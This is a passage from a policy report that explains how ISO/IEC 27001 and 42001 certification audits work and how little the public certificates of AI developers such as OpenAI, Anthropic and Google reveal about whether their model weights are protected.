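Asking an employee to open a forbidden file is a small test of one control. A penetration tester would go much further, for instance by sending staff fake login pages, exploiting unpatched software and moving from machine to machine until something stopped the attack. The rules for certification audits do not require anything like this. IAS lists interviews, observation, and review of documents and records as audit methods, but says auditors are not limited to these.

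This follows from the purpose of the audit, which is to determine whether Birch meets the requirements and follows its own procedures. An attempted break-in is poor evidence of either. Birch could fail to stop a skilled attacker and still conform, if it had assessed the risk and accepted it, or it could stop the attacker by luck while neglecting half of its procedures. A realistic attack also takes weeks of specialist work, could disrupt live services, and would use up an audit budget that has to cover subjects from staff training to management reviews.

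Testing is the client's job, and the auditor checks how the client does it. For the control on checking systems for technical compliance, the 2007 table's guidance for auditors is to "assess process and follow-up". Under the 2024 edition, certification bodies must require the client to give access to reports of independent security reviews. If Birch had hired penetration testers, the auditor could read their report and ask whether Birch had fixed the weaknesses they found. The value of this evidence depends on how hard the testers tried and whether Birch allowed them to target the weights.

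### Nonconformities and the decision

When auditors find that Birch does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity. They must tie it to a specific requirement, set out the evidence, and discuss it with Birch to make sure the evidence is accurate. They may not suggest the cause or a solution, because they would then be checking their own advice at the next audit.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can together amount to a major one if they indicate a systemic failure. An auditor would probably record a minor nonconformity if one former employee still had an account on a test system, and a major one if Birch's policy required a monthly review of who can read the weights and nobody had ever done one. Auditors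 have room for judgement between these cases, and the grade makes a large difference to the client.

Birch must analyse the cause of each nonconformity and describe both the correction and the corrective action. Closing the former employee's account is a correction, while changing the process so that the personnel department reports every departure to the security team is a corrective action. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that Birch has carried out both before it issues the certificate. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must conduct stage 2 again. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept Birch's plan, so a newly certified developer may still have known faults that it has only promised to fix.

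The auditors recommend whether to certify Birch, but people who did not take part in the audit make the decision. They review the audit report, the nonconformities and Birch's response to them. Under the 2007 edition, they should not normally overturn a negative recommendation, and must document their reasons if they do. This separation offers limited protection against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client, because those who decide work for or under the same certification body and depend largely on what the auditors chose to examine and write down.

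### Surveillance and recertification

The three-year cycle begins with the certification decision. The certification body must carry out the first surveillance audit within 12 months of that decision, and at least one surveillance audit in each calendar year without a recertification audit. It conducts the recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires, and the decision to recertify begins a new cycle.

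A surveillance audit is narrower than the initial one. Under the 2007 text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, it normally covers internal audits, management reviews, changes to the system, corrective actions for earlier nonconformities, and selected parts of ISO/IEC 27001. A particular control may therefore go unexamined for a year or more. If the audit goes well, the team leader's positive conclusion is enough to keep the certificate in force, and no one else has to make a new decision. According to IAS's summary, a major finding leads to a review by competent staff who did not carry out the audit.

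If the client does not correct a nonconformity within the agreed time, the 2007 edition requires the certification body to reduce the scope of the certificate, suspend it or withdraw it. It also calls for special arrangements when a client makes major changes to its system. This matters for a frontier developer, which may move its weights to a new data centre weeks after an audit, but the provision can only work if the certification body finds out about the move.

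### Special rules for security and AI audits

ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets additional rules for security audits. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) required certification bodies to use the 2024 edition for all clients by 31 March 2026.

Some requirements concern auditors' competence. HKAS, which combines the 2024 edition with its own criteria, expects each auditor to know all the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001 and the security risks of the client's business sector. The team as a whole must know the Annex A controls and the technical aspects of what it audits. A new auditor must have trained in at least one initial or recertification audit and one surveillance audit, with at least ten days on site in the past five years. The 2024 edition removed some other numerical minimums, including four years of full-time practical work experience, so certification bodies now have more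 freedom to decide what experience is enough.

These rules should mean that Birch's auditors understand access control and encryption, but they may not understand how a developer trains and serves a frontier model, or how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal one. The certification body can add a technical expert to the team. An expert who is not an auditor must work alongside one, and the expert's hours do not count towards the required audit time.

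The 2024 edition also changed the rules for remote audits. A certification body must now analyse the risks before it audits remotely, considering factors such as the client's sector and the scope of the certificate. It may not use remote methods if they pose unacceptable risks to the audit's effectiveness. However, it no longer needs its accreditation body's approval when remote work makes up more than 30 per cent of the planned on-site time. Remote methods suit many tasks, such as reading policies or interviewing managers, but they are less convincing for physical controls because the client decides where to point the camera.

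ISO/IEC 42006:2025 has the same role for audits of an AI management system (AIMS). It contains specific technical competence requirements, rules for remote audits and a mandatory annex on audit time, followed by worked examples. It explains that auditors need specialized knowledge because AI presents challenges of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. Security is not on that list, which fits ISO/IEC 42001's emphasis on responsible AI in general.

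Before July 2025, certification bodies issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates under the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which required them to show that they were competent for each audit, document their procedure for setting audit time, and keep the auditors out of the certification decision. An accreditation body could assess them on all of this. But no published international standard specified what an AIMS auditor must know about AI or how many days the audit should take, so each certification body had to set its own requirements, subject to its accreditation body's approval. Two early certificates might therefore have been based on rather different amounts of audit work. Anthropic's certificate, announced in January 2025, is from this early period and would normally be due for recertification around the start of 2028.

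### How many days an audit takes

The number of auditor days, each a full working day for one auditor, gives some idea of how closely auditors can look. For security audits, certification bodies start from a chart that relates the number of people in scope to auditor days. The figures below come from the 2007 edition. The 2024 chart seems to be similar but not identical. An example in European Accreditation's *Question 48.5* (2024) gives 10 days for 50 people and 13 days for 150, the same as in 2007, but another example implies different figures for very small organizations.

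For 1,551 to 2,025 people, the chart gives 21 days for the initial audit, including both stages. Surveillance should take about a third of that each year, or 7 days. Recertification should take about two thirds, or 14 days. Birch's first certification and the cycle that follows it would therefore require

21 + 7 + 7 + 14 = 49 auditor days,

and each later cycle of the same size would require 28. The recertification figure depends on the company's size at the time. If Birch had grown to 4,000 people by the third year, an initial audit would take 24 days, and recertification about 16.

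The 21 days include planning and report writing. Under the 2007 edition, these should not reduce time on site below 70 per cent of the total, which leaves at least 14.7 days, or about a week for a team of three. If the auditors worked eight hours a day and spent all their time on site examining the 93 controls in Annex A, they would have about an hour and a quarter for each. In practice they have less, because they must also cover the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

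The 2024 edition introduced a rule that the certification body may count a group of people who do identical work as the square root of their number, rounded up. Suppose 900 of Birch's staff answer customers' questions from a script and 400 label data from fixed instructions. The 900 would count as 30 and the 400 as 20. With the remaining 700 staff, Birch would have an effective total of 750, for which the 2007 chart gives 17.5 days.

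European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, ruled in *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) that a certification body must apply the square root separately to each group of staff doing identical work, not to the whole company. Applying it to the whole company would treat Birch's 2,000 staff as 45 and cut the initial audit to 8.5 days. European Accreditation wanted such large reductions only for simple work that requires limited skill, is done under others' direction and has little effect on the management system. Engineers who can read the weights would clearly not qualify.

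A narrower scope reduces the time further. If Birch certified only the service it sells to customers, with 300 people in scope, the chart would give 15 days.

| What Birch certifies | People counted | Initial audit | Surveillance, per year | Recertification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 2,000 | 21 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| Whole company, with square-root reduction | 750 | 17.5 days | about 6 days | about 12 days |
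| Customer service only | 300 | 15 days | 5 days | 10 days |

The narrow audit is more intensive for each person in scope, but the auditors would not examine the computers on which Birch trains its models. They would still have some reason to ask about those computers, because the 2007 edition required the client's risk assessment to include any connections with services outside the scope, and Birch must move the finished weights from the training computers to the customer service.

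These figures are only starting points. European Accreditation's *Question 36.8 Audit time for ISO/IEC 27006* (2018) records an agreement that the chart is a continuum rather than a series of steps, so a certification body might reach a slightly different number for 2,000 people. The certification body then adjusts that number. The 2007 edition allows more time for complex processes, heavy regulation or several buildings, and less for a mature management system or a client that the certification body already knows. A frontier developer should get more time than the chart gives. But audit time on the chart rises slowly, from 5 days for a company of ten to 28 for one of 10,000, and the 2007 guide to complexity puts any organization with more than 100 servers in its highest category, so server count would not distinguish Birch from a medium-sized web business.

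### What accreditation adds

An accreditation body checks that a certification body follows these rules. It can examine how the certification body selects auditors, calculates audit time and separates the audit from the decision. When the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 appeared, for example, UKAS, the British accreditation body, required each certification body to submit an analysis of the changes and a plan for making them. Under UKAS's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), a certification body that missed the deadline faced suspension for up to six months and then the loss of its accreditation for ISMS certification.

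However, accreditation bodies do not repeat the audits themselves. For the move to the 2024 edition, the IAF required them to spend at least one day assessing each certification body, mostly by reviewing its documents, but did not require them to watch it conduct an audit. Accreditation is evidence that a certification body is competent in general, but much weaker evidence that a particular audit team looked carefully at a particular developer.

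Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which succeeded the IAF in January 2026, also replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, the IAF's counterpart for laboratories. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, it is now the single body that manages mutual recognition across all areas of conformity assessment. The merger did not itself change what an auditor must do, because ISO and IEC write the auditing standards.

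An unaccredited certification body faces no such checks. It could audit all 2,000 of Birch's staff in three days, or let the auditor who befriended the client also make the certification decision, and still put "ISO/IEC 27001" on the document it issues. The 2007 edition defines a certificate as a document that carries an accreditation symbol or statement, so a reader can look for this mark and confirm it with the accreditation body.

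## What a certificate makes public and what stays confidential

A certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but must keep almost everything else it learns about the client confidential. Auditors can read Birch's risk assessment, test who can open its model weights and list the faults they find. An outsider sees only a certificate with a scope, some dates and often a disclaimer.

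### The confidentiality rule

Section 8 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to publish some information about itself without waiting for a request, including how it audits, how it grants, suspends and withdraws certificates, and how it handles complaints, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016). European Accreditation's *Question 37.21 Public information according to ISO 17021-1 § 8.1* (2019) accepts a PDF that the website's own search function cannot find, but not a brochure that people have to request by phone.

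On request, the certification body must also give a client's name, its city and country, and the standard, scope, and status of its certificate. It may also publish these details. In exceptional cases, the client can have access to them restricted, for example for security reasons.

All other information about the client is confidential unless the client has made it public. The certification body needs the client's written consent to share it with anyone else. If a law requires disclosure, or a contract with an accreditation body authorizes it, the certification body must notify the client unless the law forbids notification.

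The rule also covers what other people report about the client. If a Birch engineer writes to the certification body that nobody has reviewed the list of people who can read the weights, the certification body can investigate but must treat the letter as confidential. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* promises that the firm will handle complaints fairly and promptly, but the firm does not make complaints against its clients public unless a court requires it.

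DAkkS, the German accreditation body, reads the rule more strictly. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* argues that a certification body must check whether the person asking has a "legitimate interest" before releasing even the details on a certificate. DAkkS also considers certification under ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 particularly sensitive. A reader may therefore learn less from a certification body in Germany than from one in the United States.

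These duties bind the certification body, not the developer. Birch could publish its own risk assessment, so keeping a document private is usually the developer's choice.

### Who can read which document

| Document | Who normally reads it | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | Standard, scope, sites, dates |
| Directory entry | Anyone, if the certification body has a public directory | Status, scope, dates |
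| Statement of Applicability | The developer, its auditors, and anyone the developer chooses | Its version or date |
| Audit report | The developer, the certification body and its accreditation body | Nothing |
| Nonconformities | The same as for the audit report | Nothing, unless the certificate's status or scope changes |
| Risk assessment | The developer and its auditors | Nothing |
| Complaints | The certification body and the person who complained | Nothing, unless the certificate's status or scope changes |

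Certificates make the Statement of Applicability, the developer's list of its controls, partly visible by referring to it. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for the telecommunications company Lumen, issued on 24 September 2026, cites version 20.0 of the Statement, dated April 2026. A customer that obtains the Statement from Lumen can check that it is the version on the certificate. Comparing an old certificate with a new one can show that the company has changed its Statement, but not whether it added a control, removed one or corrected a spelling mistake.

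### Google's certificate of November 2024

EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for Google is an example of a detailed certificate. EY CertifyPoint is a Dutch certification body within the accounting and consulting group EY. The certificate is for ISO/IEC 27017, a standard on security controls for cloud services, and depends on a separate ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The first of its nine pages gives the result, and the other eight give the scope.

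| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certificate number | 2016-004b |
| Certified since | 15 April 2016 |
| Issued | 10 May 2024 |
| Reissued | 27 November 2024 |
| Expires | 14 May 2027 |
| Linked ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | 2012-001b |
| Statement of Applicability | Dated 17 July 2024 |
| Customers | "Enterprise Customers" |
| Products | About 160 |
| Sites | About 130 data centres and more than 100 offices |

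The previous certification cycle ended on 14 May 2024, so Google renewed its certificate without a gap. The certificate doesn't include a reason for the November reissue. According to IAS, certification contracts must require clients to report new sites and major changes to their systems without delay, and such a report could lead to a reissue. The Statement of Applicability is two months newer than the May certificate, so Google must have updated or reapproved it between May and November.

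EY CertifyPoint recognises this certificate only until either it or the linked ISO/IEC 27001 certificate expires. Anyone relying on it in 2026 therefore has to check both certificates.

The scope is limited to "Enterprise Customers", a term the certificate does not define. The product list includes Gemini for Google Cloud and Generative AI on Vertex AI, through which businesses use Google's models, but not the consumer Gemini app. It also includes AI Platform Training and Prediction, but customers use that service to train their own models, so its listing is not evidence that the certificate covers the computers on which Google trained Gemini.

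It is unclear whether the scope includes the weights of Google's own models. Google must keep copies of the weights on the machines that run Gemini for its business customers. The scope covers the listed products "along with the data contained or collected by those offering(s)". Weights could count as data that a product contains, but the phrase could also mean only customers' data. Even if weights count, the scope would cover only the copies in these products, and Google might have other copies on research and training machines.

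The site list does not settle the question either. It names data centres by city, such as Council Bluffs in Iowa and Hamina in Finland, but the scope is also limited by product, so a listed data centre may contain machines that are outside it. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is not among the five corporate entities that the certificate lists as within the scope. This is weak evidence that its work is out of scope, because the list concerns the companies through which Google does business with its customers.

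Near its end, the certificate also describes the information security management system (ISMS) as "restricted as defined in" an internal Google manual, which a manager reviewed on 15 July 2024. The certificate does not reproduce the manual, so its nine pages do not give the full boundary of what EY CertifyPoint certified.

### What certifiers disclaim

EY CertifyPoint warns readers at the foot of the first page not to take the certificate as "any form of assurance" about how well the organization performs, citing the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments." Schellman tells readers of Lumen's certificate that its audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" and that certification does not guarantee that an organization is safe from breaches.

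This wording follows from sampling. Auditors who check 20 of Birch's 2,000 user accounts can conclude that its process for approving access seems to work, but they cannot vouch for the other accounts or for any that Birch creates later. Assurance about performance would have to cover every account on every day until the certificate expired.

A complete audit would not remove the need for a disclaimer. Alder, the invented developer that accepted the risk of theft by a state, could pass such an audit and still lose its weights to a state. ISO27001security explains that, under ISO/IEC 27006-1, auditors use ISO/IEC 27001's list of controls only to check that the client included or excluded controls in the way ISO/IEC 27001 requires, not as a test the client must pass.

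Certifiers also have a legal motive for their disclaimers. Schellman provides the information on its certificate "AS IS" and disclaims all warranties, which protects it from lawsuits. It would presumably use the same wording after an excellent audit as after a hasty one, so the disclaimers are poor evidence that any particular audit was weak. They do strongly suggest that the firms that know these audits best do not want anyone to treat a certificate as a guarantee against theft.

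Another common disclaimer is that the certificate does not certify products. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Aperian, a company with an online platform, states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that A-LIGN has certified the company's products, processes or services, even those within the scope. Schellman similarly does not authorize its clients to label products, processes or services based on its certificate.

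These warnings come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires certification bodies to control how clients advertise. Schellman's *ISO 27001 Certification Marketing Guidelines* allow a client to announce that Schellman has certified its ISMS, provided that it names the standard. The client may not imply that Schellman has certified the client's products, or that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. A developer could therefore say that it has a certified ISMS, but it would break the rules by saying "our model is ISO 27001 certified" or by citing a certificate for a chat service as evidence that its training computers are secure.

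According to IAS, a certification body must act against misleading claims, and its options range from requesting a correction to publishing the offence or going to court. In practice, enforcement depends largely on how closely the body monitors its clients' advertising. Schellman reserves the right to suspend or withdraw a certificate if the client "purposefully" made incorrect references to its status, but it is hard to prove that a marketing department's error was deliberate rather than careless.

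### Checking a certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certificate to carry an expiry or recertification date, a unique code, the edition of the standard, the scope, and the name, address and mark of the certification body. An accreditation symbol may appear beside the mark. According to RoyalCert, a certification body, certificates under the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 must also disclose when a client has few or no physical sites and the auditors worked remotely. This disclosure matters for a developer whose weights are on someone else's machines. Google's 2024 certificate cites the older edition, so the requirement did not apply to it.

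The document may be out of date or forged, so the next step is to confirm it with the certification body that issued it. Certification bodies differ in how easy they make this. Schellman has a public directory searchable by company, certificate number or standard. A-LIGN asks readers to contact it. EY directs them to a contact form or to IAF CertSearch, although an older French EY page listed many clients and their certificate numbers.

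A directory entry can be very short. One in BSI's *Check company, site and product certificates* gives a certificate number, a start date in 2016, an expiry date in 2028 and the scope "Externalized IT physical infrastructure housed in Third-Party Co-Loc Data Centre." This scope limits the certificate to equipment in a rented data centre. A customer who saw only the company's name and "ISO/IEC 27001" might assume that the certificate also covered the company's software developers.

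IAF CertSearch, the international database of accredited certificates, lets readers check many firms' certificates in one place. IAF (2023) required accredited certification bodies to upload each certificate's number, scope, sites, dates and status, and to update the data at least monthly. By January 2025 they had uploaded more than 2.5 million certifications (Johnston, 2025). Users can sign up for alerts when a certificate's status changes.

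A valid certificate can be missing from CertSearch. UKAS told British certification bodies that uploading was mandatory from October 2024, but DAkkS does not enforce the requirement and warns that uploading could break German accreditation law. *IAF Database (CertSearch)* (Garner, 2025) reports that eight certification bodies in the United States had asked for an exemption by April 2025. If the accreditation body grants one, users have to contact the certification body directly. A certification body can also hide an entry if the client does national security work, if publication would create a significant safety risk, or if a government requires secrecy. A developer with defence contracts might qualify.

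Finally, the reader should check the certification body's own accreditation, which can change while a certificate is in force. ANAB records that EY CertifyPoint's accreditation with it ended voluntarily on 24 February 2026, about 15 months before Google's certificate expires. This does not make the certificate invalid. ANAB's record covers only its own accreditations, and EY still describes EY CertifyPoint as accredited and offers details on request. A reader would need to find out which body's accreditation covers this certificate. Accreditation can also end or pause against a certifier's will. UKAS's *Sanctions* shows that UKAS suspended two certification bodies entirely between April and June 2026.

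### What suspension and withdrawal reveal

A change in a certificate's status is almost the only way bad news about a client becomes public. During a suspension, Schellman treats the certificate as invalid and shows the suspension in its directory, and the client must stop advertising the certificate. CertSearch lists each certificate as active, suspended or withdrawn, and under IAF rules this information must stay there for at least three years after the decision.

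But the database has no field for the reason a certificate was suspended or withdrawn, and the possible reasons differ greatly in seriousness. Under EY CertifyPoint's *Certification approach and conditions* (2021), for example, the firm may suspend or withdraw a certificate if the client fails to correct a major nonconformity in time or the firm receives a legitimate complaint, but also if the client delays an audit, misuses a logo, or chooses not to renew after three years. If Birch's certificate changed to "withdrawn", an outsider could not tell whether auditors had found the weights unprotected or Birch had decided to stop paying for audits.

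Accreditation bodies can be more open about the certifiers they oversee. ANAB gives a reason, if only a word or two, for each withdrawal of a certifier's accreditation. Most are listed as "Voluntary", but one from 2023 is listed as "Financial/Nonconforming". A similar label for clients' withdrawn certificates would at least let readers tell failures from business decisions.

An "active" status is also hard to interpret. Suppose auditors find three major nonconformities in how Birch restricts access to its weights, and Birch fixes them before the deadline. Its certificate can remain active throughout, and the public never hears about them. A theft doesn't necessarily change the status either. EY CertifyPoint doesn't include theft in its examples of reasons for a status change, though a theft could expose a major nonconformity or prompt a complaint.

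If the certification body reduces the scope, it issues a revised certificate and the client must amend its advertising. A reader can detect the reduction by comparing the two versions, but only if somebody kept the old one. A developer that removed its training computers from the scope would still have a valid certificate, but the scope wording would no longer include them.

### The case for confidentiality

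ISO/IEC 17021-1 justifies its confidentiality rule by the access that auditors need. In the passage that DAkkS quotes, not disclosing confidential information is "essential" if a certification body is to gain "privileged access". Suppose an auditor asks a Birch engineer how often anyone reviews the logs of access to the weights, and nobody has reviewed them since the spring. In a confidential audit, the engineer can say so, and Birch gets a nonconformity to correct. If the answer were going into a public report, Birch's lawyers might well coach the engineer beforehand and give the auditors as few documents as possible, so the public would get a longer report based on worse information.

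A public report could also help thieves. A list of Birch's uncorrected minor nonconformities would show an attacker where to start, and so would a network diagram or a record of which staff can read the weights. Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model, so a developer has good reason to be more cautious about such details than most companies.

This argument justifies some of the secrecy better than the rest. It is strong for open faults and technical designs. It is much weaker for a Statement of Applicability, which may record only that the company uses encryption and logging, as any attacker would already assume. It hardly applies to the number of auditor days or to whether the scope includes model weights. Companies and authorities also disagree about what is dangerous to reveal. Google lists the cities of its data centres, whereas DAkkS says operators of critical infrastructure must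 have the chance to consult their security authorities before anyone publishes their locations.

Another drawback of confidentiality is that it protects weak auditors as well as their clients. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes both openness and confidentiality among its principles (ISO, 2015), but the openness extends mainly to procedures and results. Only Birch, its certification body and the accreditation body are likely to see how thorough Birch's audit was. If Alder's auditors spent an hour on the machines that hold its weights and Birch's spent two days, the two certificates would not show the difference.

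## What frontier developers' certificates cover

Developers mostly describe the scope of their certificates by naming products they sell. According to its *Trust Portal*, OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers its "API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". Anthropic lists its certificates in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API.

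The reason is largely commercial. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) explains that organizations generally build their scopes around customer-facing services, because customers are usually the ones who ask for certification. A bank that wants to send its documents through an AI service needs to know whether they will be safe, and a certificate for the service is relevant evidence. The bank has little reason to ask about the computers training the developer's next model. Schellman adds that a company can choose a broader scope, but this can mean paying for more auditor days and might not win it more customers.

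### Who holds which certificate

CEPA, a policy research organization, names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It describes the certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft as covering "parts of their AI operations" but does not say which parts.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat were first certified in March 2025 and passed another audit in 2026 with no nonconformities. Microsoft also added Copilot Studio to the certified system. Help Net Security calls the second audit a recertification, but certificates normally last three years, so it may have been a surveillance audit combined with a scope extension. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that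 two more services were certified. One of them, Azure AI Foundry Models, gives customers access to models that include OpenAI's.

IBM is unusual in naming specific models. It announced that Schellman had certified the company after a process of less than three months, and that the certification validates that its Granite models align with best practices for responsible AI. Outsiders can learn little from this about how well IBM protects models from theft, because it releases Granite as open source and anyone can download it.

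The certifiers' documents are the best evidence for the cloud companies' security certificates. EY CertifyPoint certified AWS under ISO/IEC 27001, and Schellman certified Microsoft. Both certificates have passed their expiry dates, so they show what the scopes were, not what they are now. OpenAI describes its certifications on its website, in *Security & privacy*.

The table below is a partial list of certificate holders. It omits Meta, xAI, Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers, any of which may also hold certificates.

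| Developer | Standard | Certifier | Date | Scope, or the nearest description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 | Not named in the announcement | Undated | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | Undated | "consumer and business AI products and models" | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 | Not named | Undated | Listed in an article about commercial products | Anthropic |
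| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | Schellman | Announced 13 January 2025 | "our AI management system" | Anthropic |
| Google | ISO/IEC 27017, linked to ISO/IEC 27001 | EY CertifyPoint | Reissued 27 November 2024, expires 14 May 2027 | About 160 products for "Enterprise Customers" | EY CertifyPoint |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | By 2026 | "parts of their AI operations" | CEPA |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 27001 | Schellman | Issued 15 May 2024, expired 17 June 2026 | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services | Schellman |
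| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | March 2025, audited again by May 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Copilot Studio | Help Net Security |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | Undated | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot | Enterprise AI World |
| Amazon | ISO/IEC 27001 | EY CertifyPoint | Reissued 22 November 2023, expired 31 October 2025 | "specified services" and "specified facilities" of AWS | EY CertifyPoint |
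| Amazon | ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | By 2026 | "parts of their AI operations" | CEPA |
| IBM | ISO/IEC 42001 | Schellman | Undated | Granite models | IBM |

### OpenAI's security certificate

OpenAI lists three services in its description of its certificate: the API, through which other companies' software can use its models, and the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and for universities. OpenAI says anyone can view the certificate on its portal. The announcement does not identify the certification body, but the certificate should, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it. The portal also lists a document called "ISO SoA", evidently the Statement of Applicability, so customers may be able to see which controls OpenAI applies.

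OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a page dated 28 July, covers eight enterprise products and three frameworks: ISO/IEC 27001, the related privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, and SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service provider's controls. Six products are in scope for all three: the API Platform, Codex (an assistant for coding and other work), ChatGPT Enterprise, and the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are each in scope for only two.

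Codex and the healthcare and teachers' versions are therefore on the July list but not in the description of the certificate. The certification body may have extended the scope since OpenAI wrote the announcement, or OpenAI may regard some of these products as versions of the services it named. A customer who wants to rely on the certificate for Codex should check the current certificate's scope statement.

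Neither list includes research or training systems. This is partly because the July page defines scope by product, and a training cluster is not a product. The page would have no row for OpenAI's training computers even if the company's information security management system (ISMS) covered them.

The page also has no row for OpenAI's consumer ChatGPT products. This matters for weights if the same model serves both API customers and consumers. OpenAI might run two copies of the model on separate machines, one within the scope and one outside it. If it uses the same machines for both services, the API's controls would also protect the consumer service's copy.

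OpenAI's wording gives some reason to think that the scope includes the machines that run its models for business customers. OpenAI describes the certified management systems as "supporting" the three services, and says that an independent auditor has evaluated the infrastructure that supports its business products. The API cannot work unless the model weights are loaded on some of that infrastructure. However, most of what OpenAI writes there about security concerns customers' data. The scope statement would be the same if the ISMS gave customers' documents the strongest protection and treated the weights as an ordinary internal file.

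### Whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

OpenAI probably has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its descriptions of its compliance do not identify the issuer. One page shows a badge with the words "ISO 42001 Certified", and CEPA also counts OpenAI among the holders, though it gives no evidence. On the same page as the badge, OpenAI writes that it maintains "certifications" under ISO/IEC 27001 but an "AI Management System" (AIMS) under ISO/IEC 42001. The second phrase does not establish that OpenAI is certified, because a company can run an AIMS that no outsider has audited.

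Two websites that track AI companies' compliance disagree about whether OpenAI is certified under the standard. Efros's *OpenAI ChatGPT & API* (2026) recorded in May that OpenAI had no certification. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026) recorded on 10 June that StackPosture had confirmed one on OpenAI's portal. Both could be right if OpenAI added the certificate to the portal between the two checks. Neither tracker is strong evidence. StackPosture does not reproduce the certificate and may have seen only a badge, and it had to correct another entry about OpenAI the same day because a link led to a different company's documents.

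There is some contrary evidence. The introduction to OpenAI's portal lists four ISO standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, even though OpenAI has updated the portal since the end of June 2026. The July compliance page has no column for the standard either. But both lists have other omissions. The introduction also omits FedRAMP 20x, part of a US government programme for approving cloud services, which StackPosture found on the portal. The compliance page has no column for PCI DSS, a security standard for card payments that OpenAI says part of ChatGPT meets.

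According to IBM, Schellman was the first certification body that ANAB recognized for ISO/IEC 42001, in 2024. CEPA reports that UKAS accredited BSI for the same work in January 2026. OpenAI could have used either firm or another. A reader would have to obtain the certificate or find it in IAF CertSearch to learn who issued it, when it expires and whether the issuer is accredited.

OpenAI describes a broader scope for its AI management system than for its security certificate. It covers consumer as well as business products, and "models", in OpenAI's roles as AI producer and AI provider. The producer role includes developing models, so this scope seems to include at least some of the work of training them.

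The broader scope of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is less useful than it appears, because that standard requires less protection against theft than ISO/IEC 27001 does. An auditor could examine how OpenAI manages model development without examining who can copy the model.

### Anthropic's two certificates

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by Schellman, also appears in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates the entry to 21 October 2025 and describes the standard in general, but not the scope of the certificate. For ISO/IEC 27001, Anthropic's help article gives the edition (2022) but no certification body or date.

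Neither the announcement nor the help article quotes the scope statement of either certificate, so the two descriptions allow different interpretations. Anthropic says that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is on its Trust Center, where a reader can look for the exact scope.

The help article covers commercial products and sends readers to another page for consumer products such as Claude Free, Pro and Max. This suggests that the certificates are for the commercial products but does not establish that they exclude the consumer ones. Anthropic may have written the article for the business customers who ask about certification. In the announcement, Anthropic described the certificate as covering "our AI management system" and did not limit the certificate to any product. If the scope statement is equally general, the certificate could cover developing models as well as selling them.

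Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), which concerns a Texas programme for cloud services, describes Claude products as running in Anthropic's "production environment", which auditors had assessed for SOC 2. A production environment is the set of systems that serves customers, and companies commonly keep it separate from their research systems. Anthropic may well have used the same boundary for its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as in the SOC 2 audit, to avoid preparing for two different audits, but the Texas document is not evidence that it did.

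Anthropic (2025) describes its protection of models more directly in its Transparency Hub, a summary of its safety practices. It says it protects its models with "two-party controls", checks on each user's access, and multifactor authentication. Two-party control normally means that one person cannot do something sensitive without a second person's approval. This would make it harder for an engineer acting alone, or a thief who had stolen one engineer's password, to copy the weights.

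These statements are Anthropic's own, and the company does not connect them to either certificate. It says that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that it makes the resulting documents available on its Trust Center. If the ISMS covers the systems that hold the weights and includes two-party control, an auditor could have tested that control. The public descriptions do not show whether this happened.

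### Where model weights are kept

A product scope is hard to interpret because a developer keeps copies of its weights in many places, and only some of those copies belong to a product. Suppose Birch, the invented developer, trains a model for 90 days. The weights change constantly during training, so Birch saves a copy, called a checkpoint, every six hours in case the machines fail, for a total of 360. If Birch keeps only one checkpoint from each day, 90 remain in storage, and the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

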